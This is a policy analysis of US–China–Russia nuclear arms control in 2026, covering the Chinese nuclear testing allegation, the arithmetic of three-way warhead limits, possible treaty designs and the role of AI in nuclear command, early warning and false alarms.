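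Feng sees this as a bargaining tactic, with China using the promise of talks and the threat to leave them to win concessions on other matters. A simpler explanation is that Beijing cares more about Taiwan than about nuclear talks.

Expectations for Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 were low. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) noted that American negotiators wanted to discuss the arsenal's growth, but China had already said it would not. It suggested that each side could instead describe the risks it saw in the other's new weapons and technologies, including AI. Trump later claimed he had received a good response on denuclearization, but Beijing did not confirm this.

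The visit had clearer results on Taiwan. Xi brought up arms sales, and by discussing them with him, Trump went against an assurance Ronald Reagan gave Taiwan in 1982, Davenport reported. Rubio insisted that American policy had not changed. In November, Trump still had not approved the arms package he was holding back. While he withholds it, China lacks the reason it gave for breaking off talks in 2024, which may be part of why quiet contacts were possible this year.

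American officials disclosed some of those contacts to the *Wall Street Journal* on 24 September, the day Xi visited the White House. They said the two governments had been discussing China's expanding arsenal and an alleged Chinese nuclear test, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). Twelve days later CNN reported that the two sides had also discussed reciprocal visits to nuclear test sites and weapons laboratories. The source quoted in CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) said China had raised the idea first.

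On 9 October senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association's magazine that China had not proposed such visits. That denial leaves open whether the two sides had discussed the idea. CNN described the discussions as informal and preliminary, held mostly around meetings of the five recognized nuclear powers, and Reuters could not confirm them. An official could easily have raised the idea in that setting without being authorized to propose it.

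Guancha repeated the claim that China had taken the initiative. It described the visits as a way to build trust and stressed that they had nothing to do with Trump's three-way framework. This is consistent with China's behavior in March, when it showed diplomats from nearly 20 countries around the 816 plant, a retired nuclear facility in Chongqing. The transparency offer that sources described before the Shenzhen summit would fit the same pattern, in which China chooses what to show and does not discuss numbers.

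The five recognized nuclear powers met again in New York in the week of 5 October. France, which chairs the group, had wanted them to discuss the test ban, a halt to the production of bomb material, ways to reduce strategic risks and, eventually, strategic stability. None of the five has described the outcome. Unofficial contacts also continue. A week before the summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) reported that its experts and former senior American officials had met Chinese counterparts in Beijing to discuss how to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorized nuclear use.

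### The dispute over nuclear testing

On 30 October 2025, before a meeting with Xi, Trump announced that the United States would resume testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The United States had observed a voluntary moratorium on nuclear explosions since 1992. Three days later, in a television interview, Trump accused China and others of testing in secret. According to the Arms Control Association, CNN reported in mid-November that neither the energy secretary nor the head of the agency responsible for American warheads thought resuming tests was feasible. By early December the administration had still not explained what Trump's order meant. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026) listed the order among the developments adding to tension between the United States and China.

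On 6 February 2026, DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for tests with yields equivalent to hundreds of tons of TNT. He said that China had concealed its tests by "decoupling", or setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions but is not in force. China and the United States have signed it but not ratified it.

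Yeaw presented the evidence later in the month. A monitoring station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur, China's old test site. He called it "a probable explosion" and said the signals did not look like mining, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

Independent seismologists could not confirm the American claim. Robert Floyd, who heads the organization that runs the treaty's monitoring network, said the network had detected two very small events twelve seconds apart. It can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tons or more, and both events were far below that level, so the data alone could not establish their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, found a signal at the right time that was consistent with an explosion. It added that earthquakes can look the same, particularly when only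 one good station has recorded the signal, and that it could neither confirm nor refute the claim.

Decoupling explains why such a small signal could matter. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that a cavity in rock would reduce a test's apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. (The record reduction in salt is a factor of 70, but China's tests at Lop Nur took place in granite and other rock.) A 300-ton test would then look like an explosion of 7.5 to 15 tons. Specialists may be able to pick out signals that small at a known test site by comparing them with recordings of earlier tests. In autumn 2026 the US government blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to get better at recognizing decoupled tests, according to Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026).

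According to the same 2012 report, explosions below 100 tons are useful for safety tests and simple low-yield weapons, while those between 100 and 1,000 tons let designers work on better implosion designs and prove compact warheads. Smaller, more efficient warheads would suit China if it wants to arm many more missiles, the motive Weitz suggests.

China calls the accusation "completely groundless" and says Washington invented it as a pretext to resume testing. Its ambassador Shen Jian called the United States "the culprit for the aggravation of the arms race", according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. Some American specialists also criticize the charges. In October 2025, Kimball and Liang described earlier American claims about very small Russian and Chinese tests as "unsubstantiated and highly debatable". Asia Times (2026) quotes them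 and another analyst, Horschig, who argues that governments now use such allegations to gain leverage over rivals.

The public evidence neither shows that China tested a weapon nor rules it out, since the monitoring network cannot reliably identify explosions this small and Washington may hold intelligence it has not released. DiNanno made the charge more than five years after the event and only three months after Trump's order, which lends some support to China's theory that the charge was a pretext. But the State Department had already voiced concern about activity at Lop Nur in 2019, long before Trump spoke of testing again.

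Floyd pointed out that the treaty provides ways to investigate smaller explosions, but only once it enters into force, which cannot happen until China and the United States ratify it. In May France, Britain and the United States proposed talks among the five nuclear powers on better ways to detect tests of any size. In October, however, the American mission to the United Nations advertised an event by claiming that the world had been "hoodwinked" into believing in a norm against testing. The Arms Control Association reported that several diplomats described Yeaw's presentation there as "confrontational". The United States will have trouble persuading China to accept closer monitoring in support of a norm that the American government itself dismisses as an illusion.

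### Signs of movement in November 2026

In his remarks for the Shenzhen meeting, Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will accept arms control, as the Arms Control Association noticed. He called nuclear weapons a "Sword of Damocles" over humanity and wanted the world to ban and destroy them all, according to Meduza's *Xi Jinping calls for total elimination of nuclear weapons at meeting* (2026).

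He may have meant this as a signal. But China has favoured abolition since it built its first weapon, and supporting it as a distant goal requires nothing of China now. The image of the sword also appears in the white paper, a few pages before the demand for "drastic and substantive" cuts. As a host welcoming two guests, he had good reason not to open with a list of what they must do first. Leaving a condition out of a short speech does not withdraw it, and no Chinese official is known to have said that China has dropped it.

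Trump gave the other hint on the morning of the summit, when he told Fox News that he would love China to stop building nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, he said the Chinese reply that they will, but ask whether he would give up 2,000 American ones. If Chinese officials did say this, they put a number on the cuts they want, which the white paper does not do, and offered to halt their build-up in return. A cut of that size would leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads, still nearly three times as many as China has.

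Trump's account of the offer is open to doubt because he did not say who had made it or when, and no Chinese official is known to have confirmed it. The figure of 2,000 may be his own, since it is half of the 4,000 weapons in the example he gave Reuters later that day. He may have been presenting an argument he expected to hear as if it were an actual offer. Even a genuine offer would fit China's existing policy, since the United States would still have to make a very large cut. Feng predicted before the meeting that Xi might suggest American and Russian reductions as a hypothetical, knowing that the other two leaders were unlikely to accept.

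The American disclosures in September may be better evidence of movement than either remark. In May China was refusing to discuss the size of its stockpile, and four months later US officials said they had been talking to China about its growing arsenal. But they described only the subject of the talks, not what the Chinese side said, so the Americans may have done most of the talking. Xi has little reason to hurry. Feng writes that Xi wants continuity and stability before the Communist Party's congress in late 2027, where many expect him to extend his rule.

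## How limits for three countries could be set

If Xi agreed to negotiate limits, the three governments would still have to decide how many weapons each could keep. Washington and Moscow settled on rough equality, which works for two countries. It stops working among three if any of them wants enough weapons to face the other two together.

### The arithmetic of two and of three

Let U, R and C stand for the American, Russian and Chinese forces, in whatever unit the negotiators choose. Each of two rivals can insist on having at least as much as the other:

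U ≥ R and R ≥ U

Both demands hold whenever U = R, whether at 1,550 warheads or at 15,000, so the negotiators only have to agree on the level. Now suppose Washington wants to match Russia and China combined, while Moscow still wants to match Washington:

U ≥ R + C and R ≥ U

Together these give R ≥ R + C, so C ≤ 0, and China would have to give up all its weapons. If China also insisted on matching the United States, U would have to be at least 2U, which is possible only if U is zero. Only a treaty for general abolition, which Trump floated on 16 November, could meet all three demands.

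British and French weapons make the conflict between these demands worse. If Moscow wants to match all three Western nuclear powers combined, its demand becomes R ≥ U + B + F, and the same steps give C ≤ −(B + F). SIPRI counts 515 warheads in the British and French stockpiles, so China's total would have to be −515 or less, which is impossible.

These are the strictest versions of the demands made in the debate, and no government has publicly stated them as formulas. *The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes softer versions, in which Washington could not accept limits that let Russia and China each match US forces, and Moscow and Beijing would refuse limits that kept their combined forces below those of the United States, Britain and France.

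Today's stockpiles satisfy both of the softer demands. Russia and China together have 5,020 warheads against 4,215 for the three Western powers, and China is far below the American level. Brookings concludes that equal ceilings for three countries have no "stable resting point". That seems right, but the demands it describes leave a good deal of room for unequal ceilings. If Russia and the United States had equal numbers, China, which now has 620 warheads, could have anything from 515 to some number below the American total. *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* (Kroenig and Marine, 2026) cites a projection of 1,500 Chinese warheads for 2035, which would still be only about two-fifths of the present American stockpile.

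### What Washington says it needs

The 2023 Strategic Posture Commission, the bipartisan body that warned Congress about two large nuclear rivals, came fairly close to the strict American demand. It wanted a force "either larger in size, different in composition, or both", The Washington Times (2023) reported. The commission also said that the United States and its allies must be ready to deter or defeat both adversaries "simultaneously" and lacked the forces for such a strategy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report*. This demand concerns what the force can do rather than a ratio, and a force of "different composition" might have no extra warheads.

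Officials have been no more exact. According to Peczeli and colleagues' summary of his February speech, DiNanno mainly wants to refuse agreements that bind the United States more tightly than its rivals. Averre reports that the Pentagon, in its 2026 defence strategy, warns of a "simultaneity problem", in which adversaries could act together in several regions. The analyst Paul Amato goes further in an article that Peczeli and colleagues summarize, proposing a nuclear force large enough for two wars, at the same time or one after the other.

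Whether the United States should count Russian and Chinese forces together when deciding how many warheads it needs depends on what those warheads are for. If they are meant to destroy enemy missiles before launch, every new Chinese silo is another target, and the number needed grows with Russian and Chinese forces combined. If they are meant to threaten unbearable retaliation, the number needed depends on how many would survive an attack, and it need not rise with every weapon the other side builds.

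In *The Three-Competitor Future*, Rusten and Melamed (2023) take the second view. American planners used to treat China as a "lesser included case", assuming that a force able to deter Russia could deter everyone else. Rusten and Melamed accept that China's growing arsenal puts this assumption in doubt, but they find it implausible that even a joint Russian and Chinese first strike could prevent massive retaliation. They think 1,550 deployed warheads would be enough at least until 2035 if Russia stays level and China does not exceed the Pentagon's forecast. They point out that experts who want more warheads have not said how many would suffice if both rivals kept pace.

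Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese officer, also doubts the joint threat. In a *South China Morning Post* commentary that RIA Novosti's sister site InoSMI translated, he asks whether a coordinated strike by Beijing and Moscow on Washington is possible. That is a fair question about the worst case, but it does not address Amato's other worry, that one country might exploit a crisis the other had started, which would not require a joint plan.

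The United States does not meet the strict demand today. Its stockpile is 74 percent of the Russian and Chinese total, and smaller than Russia's alone. If China reached 1,000 warheads and the other two stockpiles did not change, the figure would fall to 69 percent; at 1,500 it would be 63 percent. The United States has 97 percent as many deployed warheads as Russia and China combined, because China keeps nearly all of its weapons in storage. An American negotiator could therefore accept the present ratio of deployed weapons far more easily than a promise of equality for China.

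### Russia's conditions and the British and French weapons

Russia's best-known condition for wider talks is that Britain and France take part. Rusten and Melamed write that Russia has also long wanted to limit American missile defences and long-range conventional weapons, and that it is reluctant to accept limits on its shorter-range nuclear weapons or intrusive inspection of warheads. Talks on the size of Russia's arsenal would therefore soon widen to include non-nuclear weapons.

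Buzhinsky, the retired Russian treaty official, told Averre that New START was "the ideal" and that transparency and predictability are better than a "gray zone". His complaint about British inspectors is not an official position, but it points to a difficulty with Russia's condition that Britain and France be included, because a treaty would normally give them rights as well as obligations.

Negotiators could avoid that by counting British and French weapons against an American limit without making the two countries parties. Suppose a treaty with Russia set a combined ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads for the United States, Britain and France. Britain and France have 400 between them, so the United States would be left with 1,150. It would be giving up its own weapons to offset weapons it does not control, and its share would shrink further if France added warheads.

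In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron disclosed a plan to enlarge France's nuclear arsenal and adopt a policy of "forward deterrence" to strengthen the security of other European states, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). Russia has a stronger case for counting French weapons if France intends them to protect its neighbours as well as itself.

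How much it matters whether British and French weapons are counted also depends on the depth of the cuts. Russia's stockpile of 4,400 warheads is slightly larger than the American, British and French stockpiles combined. If the United States and Russia each cut by half while Britain and France made no cuts, Russia would have 2,200 warheads and the three Western countries would have 2,365. The Western total would exceed Russia's once the cuts passed about 26 percent. The Western countries already have more deployed warheads, 2,170 to Russia's 1,796. Russia nevertheless signed New START, which left out British and French weapons, so it has shown it can set aside the condition that they be counted for a treaty it likes. Doing so would be easier in a freeze or a shallow cut than in the halving Trump has talked about.

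### Golden Dome

Missile defence can make it hard for even two countries to agree on equal limits. Suppose an American system could stop one in ten Russian warheads, and Moscow wanted enough warheads for the number getting through to match the American total. If the United States had 1,550 warheads, Russia would need 1,722. Moscow would therefore not regard a limit of 1,550 each as equal, but Washington would not agree to let Russia have 172 more.

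The effect is larger for China. A force that must retaliate after an attack needs K / (s × (1 − d)) warheads, where K is the number that must arrive, s is the share that survives the attack, and d is the share of those survivors that defences stop. Suppose Chinese planners want 30 warheads to arrive after a strike that destroys nine-tenths of their force. They need 300 if there are no defences, 600 if defences stop half, and 1,200 if defences stop three-quarters. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a ceiling of 1,000 might look generous to Beijing one year and dangerous a few years later if defences improve.

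Trump announced Golden Dome in January 2025 to protect the United States against all missile attacks. Nobody knows what share of warheads it would stop. Zhou thinks the plan rests on a delusion that the United States can dominate space, and he notes that American and Israeli defences have repeatedly proved vulnerable to Iranian missiles and drones. Chinese planners may still add weapons to counter the system they fear, because new warheads and missiles take years to build and they cannot wait to see how well it performs. China also worries about its possible offensive uses in space, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

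The United States could in theory use missile defences to compensate for being outnumbered. According to Peczeli and colleagues, Charles Richard, a retired admiral, told the Senate in February that missile defence can strengthen deterrence, but only if the country can also credibly threaten to punish an attacker. Russia and China could respond with more warheads, and Gottemoeller expects both to bring up the US missile defence system in any negotiation.

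A treaty could deal with defences without capping them. Brookings proposes including missile, air and counter-drone defences in data exchanges. Albertson, a former arms control official, would let the parties to a US–Russian agreement withdraw if American defences grew. Neither idea would reassure Chinese planners as much as a limit, but Trump could accept either without giving up the project.

### Six designs with today's numbers

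The table applies six designs to SIPRI's stockpile figures for January 2026. *The 700 Club* (Lewis 2026), published two days after the summit, provides the launcher figures and proposes the limit of 700. The other ceilings are examples. The last row uses the deployed warheads that Washington and Moscow declared in 2022.

| Design | Who must cut | Who may build | What others could check | Likeliest objector |
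|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling of 1,850 warheads | US 1,850; Russia 2,550 | China 1,230 | Stored warheads only with new inspections | United States |
| Equal cuts of 50 percent | US 1,850; Russia 2,200; China 310 | Nobody | As above | China |
| Ceilings of 3,000 for the US and Russia, 1,000 for China | US 700; Russia 1,400 | China 380 | As above | China |
| Freeze at current levels | Nobody | Nobody | Launchers by satellite; warheads hardly at all | China |
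| 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers each | Nobody | US 41; Russia 160; China about 208 | Most launchers by satellite | Americans who want a larger force |
| US–Russian cap of 1,550 deployed warheads; Chinese promise to stay under 1,000 in all | Nobody | US 130; Russia 1; China 380 | US and Russian missiles if inspections resume; China by estimate | American critics of unverified promises |

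An equal ceiling for all three countries is the simplest limit to explain. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, recommends talks towards equal limits on specific warheads and delivery systems. If the ceiling were 1,850 warheads each, half the American stockpile, China could triple its arsenal with American consent, and Russia and China together could have twice as many warheads as the United States. Quincy's proposal is more workable because it would cover only specific weapons. For example, a ceiling of 475 launchers each for intercontinental missiles would require no cuts, since China has 475, the United States 400 and Russia 324.

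Equal percentage cuts keep the ratio between the arsenals the same but hurt the smallest most. If nine-tenths of each arsenal were destroyed and defences stopped half of the remaining warheads, China would deliver about 15 warheads from an arsenal of 310, and the United States about 92 from an arsenal of 1,850. China would also be cutting at the same time as the two larger powers, although it wants them to go first.

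Unequal ceilings fit the stated interests better. If the limits were 3,000 warheads each for the United States and Russia and 1,000 for China, only the United States and Russia would have to cut, and China would have room to grow. The United States would have 75 percent as many warheads as Russia and China combined, roughly the same as now. Russia and China together would have 4,000 warheads, against 3,515 for the United States, Britain and France, so these limits also meet both of the softer demands that Brookings describes.

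China could still refuse to sign a document that gives it a third of what the others are allowed. Rusten and Melamed report that Beijing sees a narrow focus on nuclear weapons as an American attempt to lock in the existing gap. Peczeli and colleagues summarize the work of Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar who would like Beijing to stop seeing arms control as a way to restrain China, and Washington to restrain its own strategic forces in return.

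Unlike the old treaties, a ceiling on whole stockpiles would let Washington limit the shorter-range Russian weapons it complains about and let Moscow limit the American reserve warheads available for upload. Rusten and Melamed suggest such a ceiling for the United States and Russia, with a lower limit inside it for deployed strategic warheads. Each country could divide the rest as it liked between shorter-range weapons and warheads in reserve. To verify the ceiling, inspectors would need some way to confirm what is in storage depots, and Lewis thinks that would mean inspections beyond anything China has accepted in any context.

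Lewis's own proposal limits missiles and bombers rather than warheads. Each president would promise to keep no more than 700 deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers in total, the old New START limit, as long as the other two did the same. The United States had 659 and Russia 540 at their last exchange of data, and Lewis puts China at about 492, so none of them would have to dismantle anything. The countries could do most of the counting by satellite, and the only document they would need is a statement from each of which systems count. In late 2009, Washington proposed a similar short political pledge to Moscow to bridge the gap between treaties. Russia refused, partly because only a ratified treaty could admit foreign inspectors, who are not part of Lewis's proposal.

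He concedes that the rules fit China awkwardly. Satellites cannot easily tell an empty silo from a loaded one, and the H-6N, China's nuclear bomber, does not sit neatly in the old categories. The silos may matter less than they seem to. If China loaded every launcher the Pentagon attributes to it, its total would be about 642, still under the limit. (The Pentagon counts 550 launchers for intercontinental missiles, more than SIPRI's 475.)

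The larger weakness of a limit on delivery vehicles is that one missile can carry several warheads. If China deployed 700 delivery vehicles with an average of three warheads each, it would have 2,100 warheads ready for use, more than the United States has now. The United States could also roughly double its deployed warheads without adding a missile. Lewis does not claim that the limit would prevent this. He wants to buy time for talks before the three countries build in earnest, because governments find it hard to stop an expansion once they have planned it. Some Americans would object even to a limit of 700, because refilling the 50 missile silos that the United States emptied under New START would alone bring its total to 709.

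The remaining design would require the least of China. Washington and Moscow would restore a cap between themselves, and Beijing would promise not to exceed a stated level. According to Peczeli and colleagues, Gottemoeller has argued for separate approaches of this kind, with New START-type limits for Russia and more transparency, rather than formal caps, for China. They also describe Albertson's plan for the US–Russian part, which includes flexible ceilings, wider data exchanges, warhead inspections, a short term and a right to withdraw if China's forces grow too much. That right would give Beijing a reason to stay within its stated level, since exceeding it could release the United States and Russia from their limits.

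Raising the shared US–Russian cap in response to Chinese growth would not help the United States catch up with the combined Russian and Chinese total. If the United States and Russia both went from 1,550 warheads to 2,000, the United States would still trail that total by the size of China's arsenal. The extra warheads might help American planners cover more Chinese targets, but Russia would also have 450 more.

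### Kimball's freeze

After the summit, Kimball proposed in the Arms Control Association's magazine that all five recognized nuclear powers freeze their forces, "especially long-range missiles and bombers", and pledge not to add warheads to existing ones. Meanwhile, the United States and Russia would return to sustained talks on a full successor to New START. He says the freeze would help create better conditions for verifiable cuts between two or more countries.

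Including Britain and France would meet Russia's best-known condition from the start. The freeze would also stop the growth in China's arsenal that makes Washington reluctant to renew limits with Moscow, and no country would have to give up existing weapons. In theory, it gives Washington more than any other design that requires no cuts.

A freeze would constrain China the most. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has additional warheads in production for future missiles, and a freeze would stop the programme with many silos still unfilled. Because China keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, a literal reading of the pledge not to add warheads would also forbid it to load weapons it already owns, while the United States and Russia kept almost 1,800 each ready for use. Negotiators would have to limit how many warheads each missile is equipped to carry, not how many are loaded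 on it. France would have to abandon its planned increase.

American critics raise a different objection, which is harder to answer. The United States has more reserve warheads available for upload than Russia does, so the pledge would restrict Washington more than Moscow. It would also rule out the quickest response to China that the Strategic Posture Commission recommended. Satellites would not show whether Russia and China were keeping the pledge. The Arms Control Association's *ACA Warns Against Calls for Buildup*, a reply to the commission, called nuclear competition a "lose-lose" path, but that is a general argument for restraint and does not help detect violations.

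A freeze on launchers alone would be easier to check and would keep part of what Kimball wants. Brookings suggests a looser alternative: governments would endorse overall benchmarks that discourage major growth above current levels without banning all growth. China could probably accept that more easily than a freeze, but the three countries could readily disagree about how much growth counts as "major".

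### Zhang's principles first

The day before the summit, Zhang proposed leaving warhead totals for later because leaders could not negotiate them in a one-day meeting. They could instead agree on the principles that would make real negotiations possible and direct experts to begin them. Zhang saw this as urgent because New START had lapsed, China's arsenal was growing and there was a plan to put interceptors in space. Zhang warned that, without restraint, the three countries were heading for an arms race "that none of them wants".

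That order makes sense because experts who started with numbers would soon be arguing about what to count and whose weapons to include, without instructions from anyone able to settle either question.

The leaders in Shenzhen did only part of what Zhang asked, since they published no principles for limits and no order to negotiate.

Sceptics doubt that agreement on principles would lead to limits. Feng's charge that Beijing uses talks to win concessions applies to talks about principles too. Even Kimball, who favours talks, says the existing dialogue among the five recognized nuclear powers has produced no tangible results on arms control or disarmament. A government also gives up very little by agreeing to principles. If China wants more warheads whatever the others do, Zhang's claim that nobody wants the race is wrong, and a long discussion of fairness would give Beijing time to build those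 warheads.

Others think talks are worth holding even with poor prospects. Williams (2026), in *Trilateral “Denuclearization”*, wanted Washington to use the Shenzhen meeting to lay the groundwork for three-way arms control and promote transparency. Kroenig and Marine think an agreement is unlikely soon but that negotiations could still serve American interests, according to the Atlantic Council's *Marine published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2026). Both views are compatible with Feng's warning if Washington does not make concessions just to get talks. A deadline for the experts would also help, because a government that was only stalling would have to miss it in public.

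## Where AI enters nuclear command and what can go wrong

A limit on warheads would not change how a country decides to fire the ones it keeps. That decision depends on sensors, computers and people, and AI could be used at any point in it. Public discussion tends to begin with an algorithm that launches a missile on its own. Perry World House points out that governments have found this case relatively easy to disavow. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep the decision. It is much less clear how AI may affect the information that reaches those humans.

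The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that the American nuclear command system consists of some 250 separate systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (September 2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, found no evidence that any nuclear state intends to build AI directly into nuclear command. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* reports that AI is already used in some components of the American system. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, mention one such use, in cybersecurity, but add that nuclear applications are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence and office work. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because software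 that looks for intruders on a network has no part in deciding whether to launch.

Almost no comparable evidence is available for Russia and China. Unlike American generals, theirs do not discuss such plans at public conferences.

### Sensing, warning and assessment

In the first step, satellites and radars detect something that may be a missile. The American systems are already partly automated, and machine learning could help them distinguish rockets from other hot or fast-moving objects. According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force in 2024 that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Software could also compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or flag sensor readings that suggest a malfunction.

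Next, officers combine the readings and judge whether an attack is under way. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, asked companies for AI that would combine radar, satellite images, video and intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. The request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026), allows at most five seconds between receiving data and displaying it, with a goal of two. The software must show its reasoning, sources and confidence. It must also feed automated command systems without a person reading the screen first.

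*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the project as a missile defence tool, while Agahi discusses it as an example of what AI could do for nuclear early warning. The two uses overlap because a rocket's flame does not show what kind of warhead the rocket carries.

Outsiders know mostly about the hardware in Russian and Chinese warning systems, such as the Chinese satellites that can detect a missile within 90 seconds. China may well use machine learning in its new warning system, since it is building the system in the 2020s, but this is only a plausible guess. The evidence about Russia is no better.

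### Advice and the order

American commanders have been fairly open about wanting AI to help prepare advice. Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in November 2024 that if a president asked for a plan, he would rather promise options in "a couple of minutes" than in a couple of hours. He meant using AI for planning, intelligence and tracking forces, and he ruled out a machine like the one that nearly starts a war in the film *WarGames*, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025).

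AI output can also reach the president without anyone in nuclear command having chosen to use AI. For this reason, Shanahan thinks language models may be the more immediate danger. An analyst with no nuclear duties might use one to summarize reports on a regional crisis, and the summary might then enter a briefing on nuclear options with no mention that AI wrote it. He wants officials to disclose any such use. He also notes that nuclear and other military systems are less clearly separated in some countries than in the United States. China's DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead, so AI that helped manage conventional DF-26 units would already be close to nuclear ones. Whether China uses AI this way is not publicly known.

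AI has little role in the launch order itself. At the conference TWZ covered, Andrew Gebara, the Air Force general responsible for nuclear policy, said the president would always make the decision. There is no public sign that Russia or China plans to give that decision to a machine, but Russia has a system that comes closer to doing so than any known elsewhere.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union put Perimeter, which Western writers often call the "Dead Hand", into service in the mid-1980s to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the leadership. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, described it publicly in 1993. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still on duty, but its present condition is secret.

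Former Soviet officials and engineers have described roughly how Perimeter works. In a crisis, the leaders switch it on. It checks for signs of nuclear explosions on the country's territory, such as flashes, shock waves and radiation, and for working communications with the General Staff. If it detects explosions and has lost contact with the General Staff, launch authority passes to a few duty officers in a protected bunker. They can launch command rockets, which fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. By most accounts, the designers considered a fully automatic version, but the leadership rejected it.

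Russia's Perimeter system is an older kind of automation, in which engineers wrote down the conditions in advance and someone with access to the design could check each one. Modern AI systems learn from examples, and even their makers often cannot explain a particular output. Perimeter can still fail because of a broken sensor or a condition nobody thought of, but it does not have to interpret a confusing situation. Russia may have added newer software since, though there is no public evidence of this.

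A government might also want more automation to make its nuclear threats more effective. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that AI could do this. Their earlier experiments found that a threat backed by an automated system may be more believable because it leaves humans less control. Soviet leaders kept Perimeter secret, so they are very unlikely to have built it to frighten Washington. A more likely benefit was that leaders who were sure of retaliation had less need to fire at the first alarm. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* nevertheless calls the use of AI for automated retaliation "highly risky" and advises against it.

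### Transmission and the weapon

Ty Neuman, an Air Force general who plans for the bomber and missile forces, told the same conference that AI should choose the fastest and most secure path for sending a president's order to the crews. In a war, he said, some channels would be compromised and no human operator could tell which. This use seems sensible because choosing a path does not change the order. But an attacker who corrupted the software could delay or divert a real order, and the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* warns that adding AI gives cyberattackers more targets.

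The best-documented use of AI on the weapons themselves is maintenance. In August 2026, TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years* reported that the US Air Force wanted a single AI interface for maintenance data scattered over 60 disconnected systems. Mistakes in maintenance would cost money and might put missiles out of action, but would be unlikely to start a war.

A weapon that finds its own way to a target would have to avoid obstacles, navigate without satellites and identify what it was attacking. The Nuclear Threat Initiative considers the technology too immature for that. Russia's Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo, would presumably need some of these abilities on a long voyage, but how autonomous it would be is unknown outside Russia.

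### False alarms

The trouble with a warning of nuclear attack is that nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of one on a given day is one in a million, the system detects 99 percent of attacks, and it gives a false alarm once in 10,000 days. Over a million days there would be about one real attack, which the system would almost certainly catch, and about 100 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore

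0.99 / (0.99 + 100) ≈ 0.01

or about 1 percent. Perfect detection would hardly change the result. All the figures are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones with much confidence, because 10,000 days is 27 years.

The chance that an alarm is real also depends on politics. If the chance of attack rises to one in a thousand during a severe crisis, an alarm from the same equipment is about 91 percent likely to be real. Agahi writes that AI may detect launches well and still lack the political and military context needed to tell whether a launch is a threat. A president would have to judge that context, and one who overestimated the chance of attack would also overestimate the chance that the alarm was real.

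The American rule that two kinds of sensor must agree guards against false alarms far better than a better sensor could. If a second system is just as good as the first and fails independently, an alarm from both on an ordinary day is about 99 percent likely to be real. But if one false alarm in ten has a cause that affects both, that probability falls to about 9 percent. This may be the strongest technical objection to fusing all the data in one AI system, because a fault in the shared software could make two independent sensors appear to agree.

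On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union had a missile alarm from a single kind of sensor. Shortly after midnight, its new warning satellites indicated that an American Minuteman missile had taken off, and then four more. Relations with the United States were very bad; less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people aboard. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to report to his superiors, and he told them it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that ground radars showed nothing. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

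Petrov stopped a false warning from moving up the chain of command, using knowledge that the satellites could not supply. The common claim that he prevented a nuclear war is probably too strong, since his superiors would still have had to assess his report and the leadership would have had to order a launch.

Modern software might have detected that the bright spots did not behave like rockets. But a model is trained on past cases, and because the satellite system was new, there may have been no recorded example of that alignment of sun, cloud and satellite.

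### Deferring to the machine

Petrov was right to distrust the equipment. Shanahan worries about the opposite habit, automation bias, which is the tendency to trust a machine too much. He expects it to be worst when people are short of time and under extreme stress. Reliable software could also make it worse, because an officer who has seen the software be right a thousand times has little practice in doubting it.

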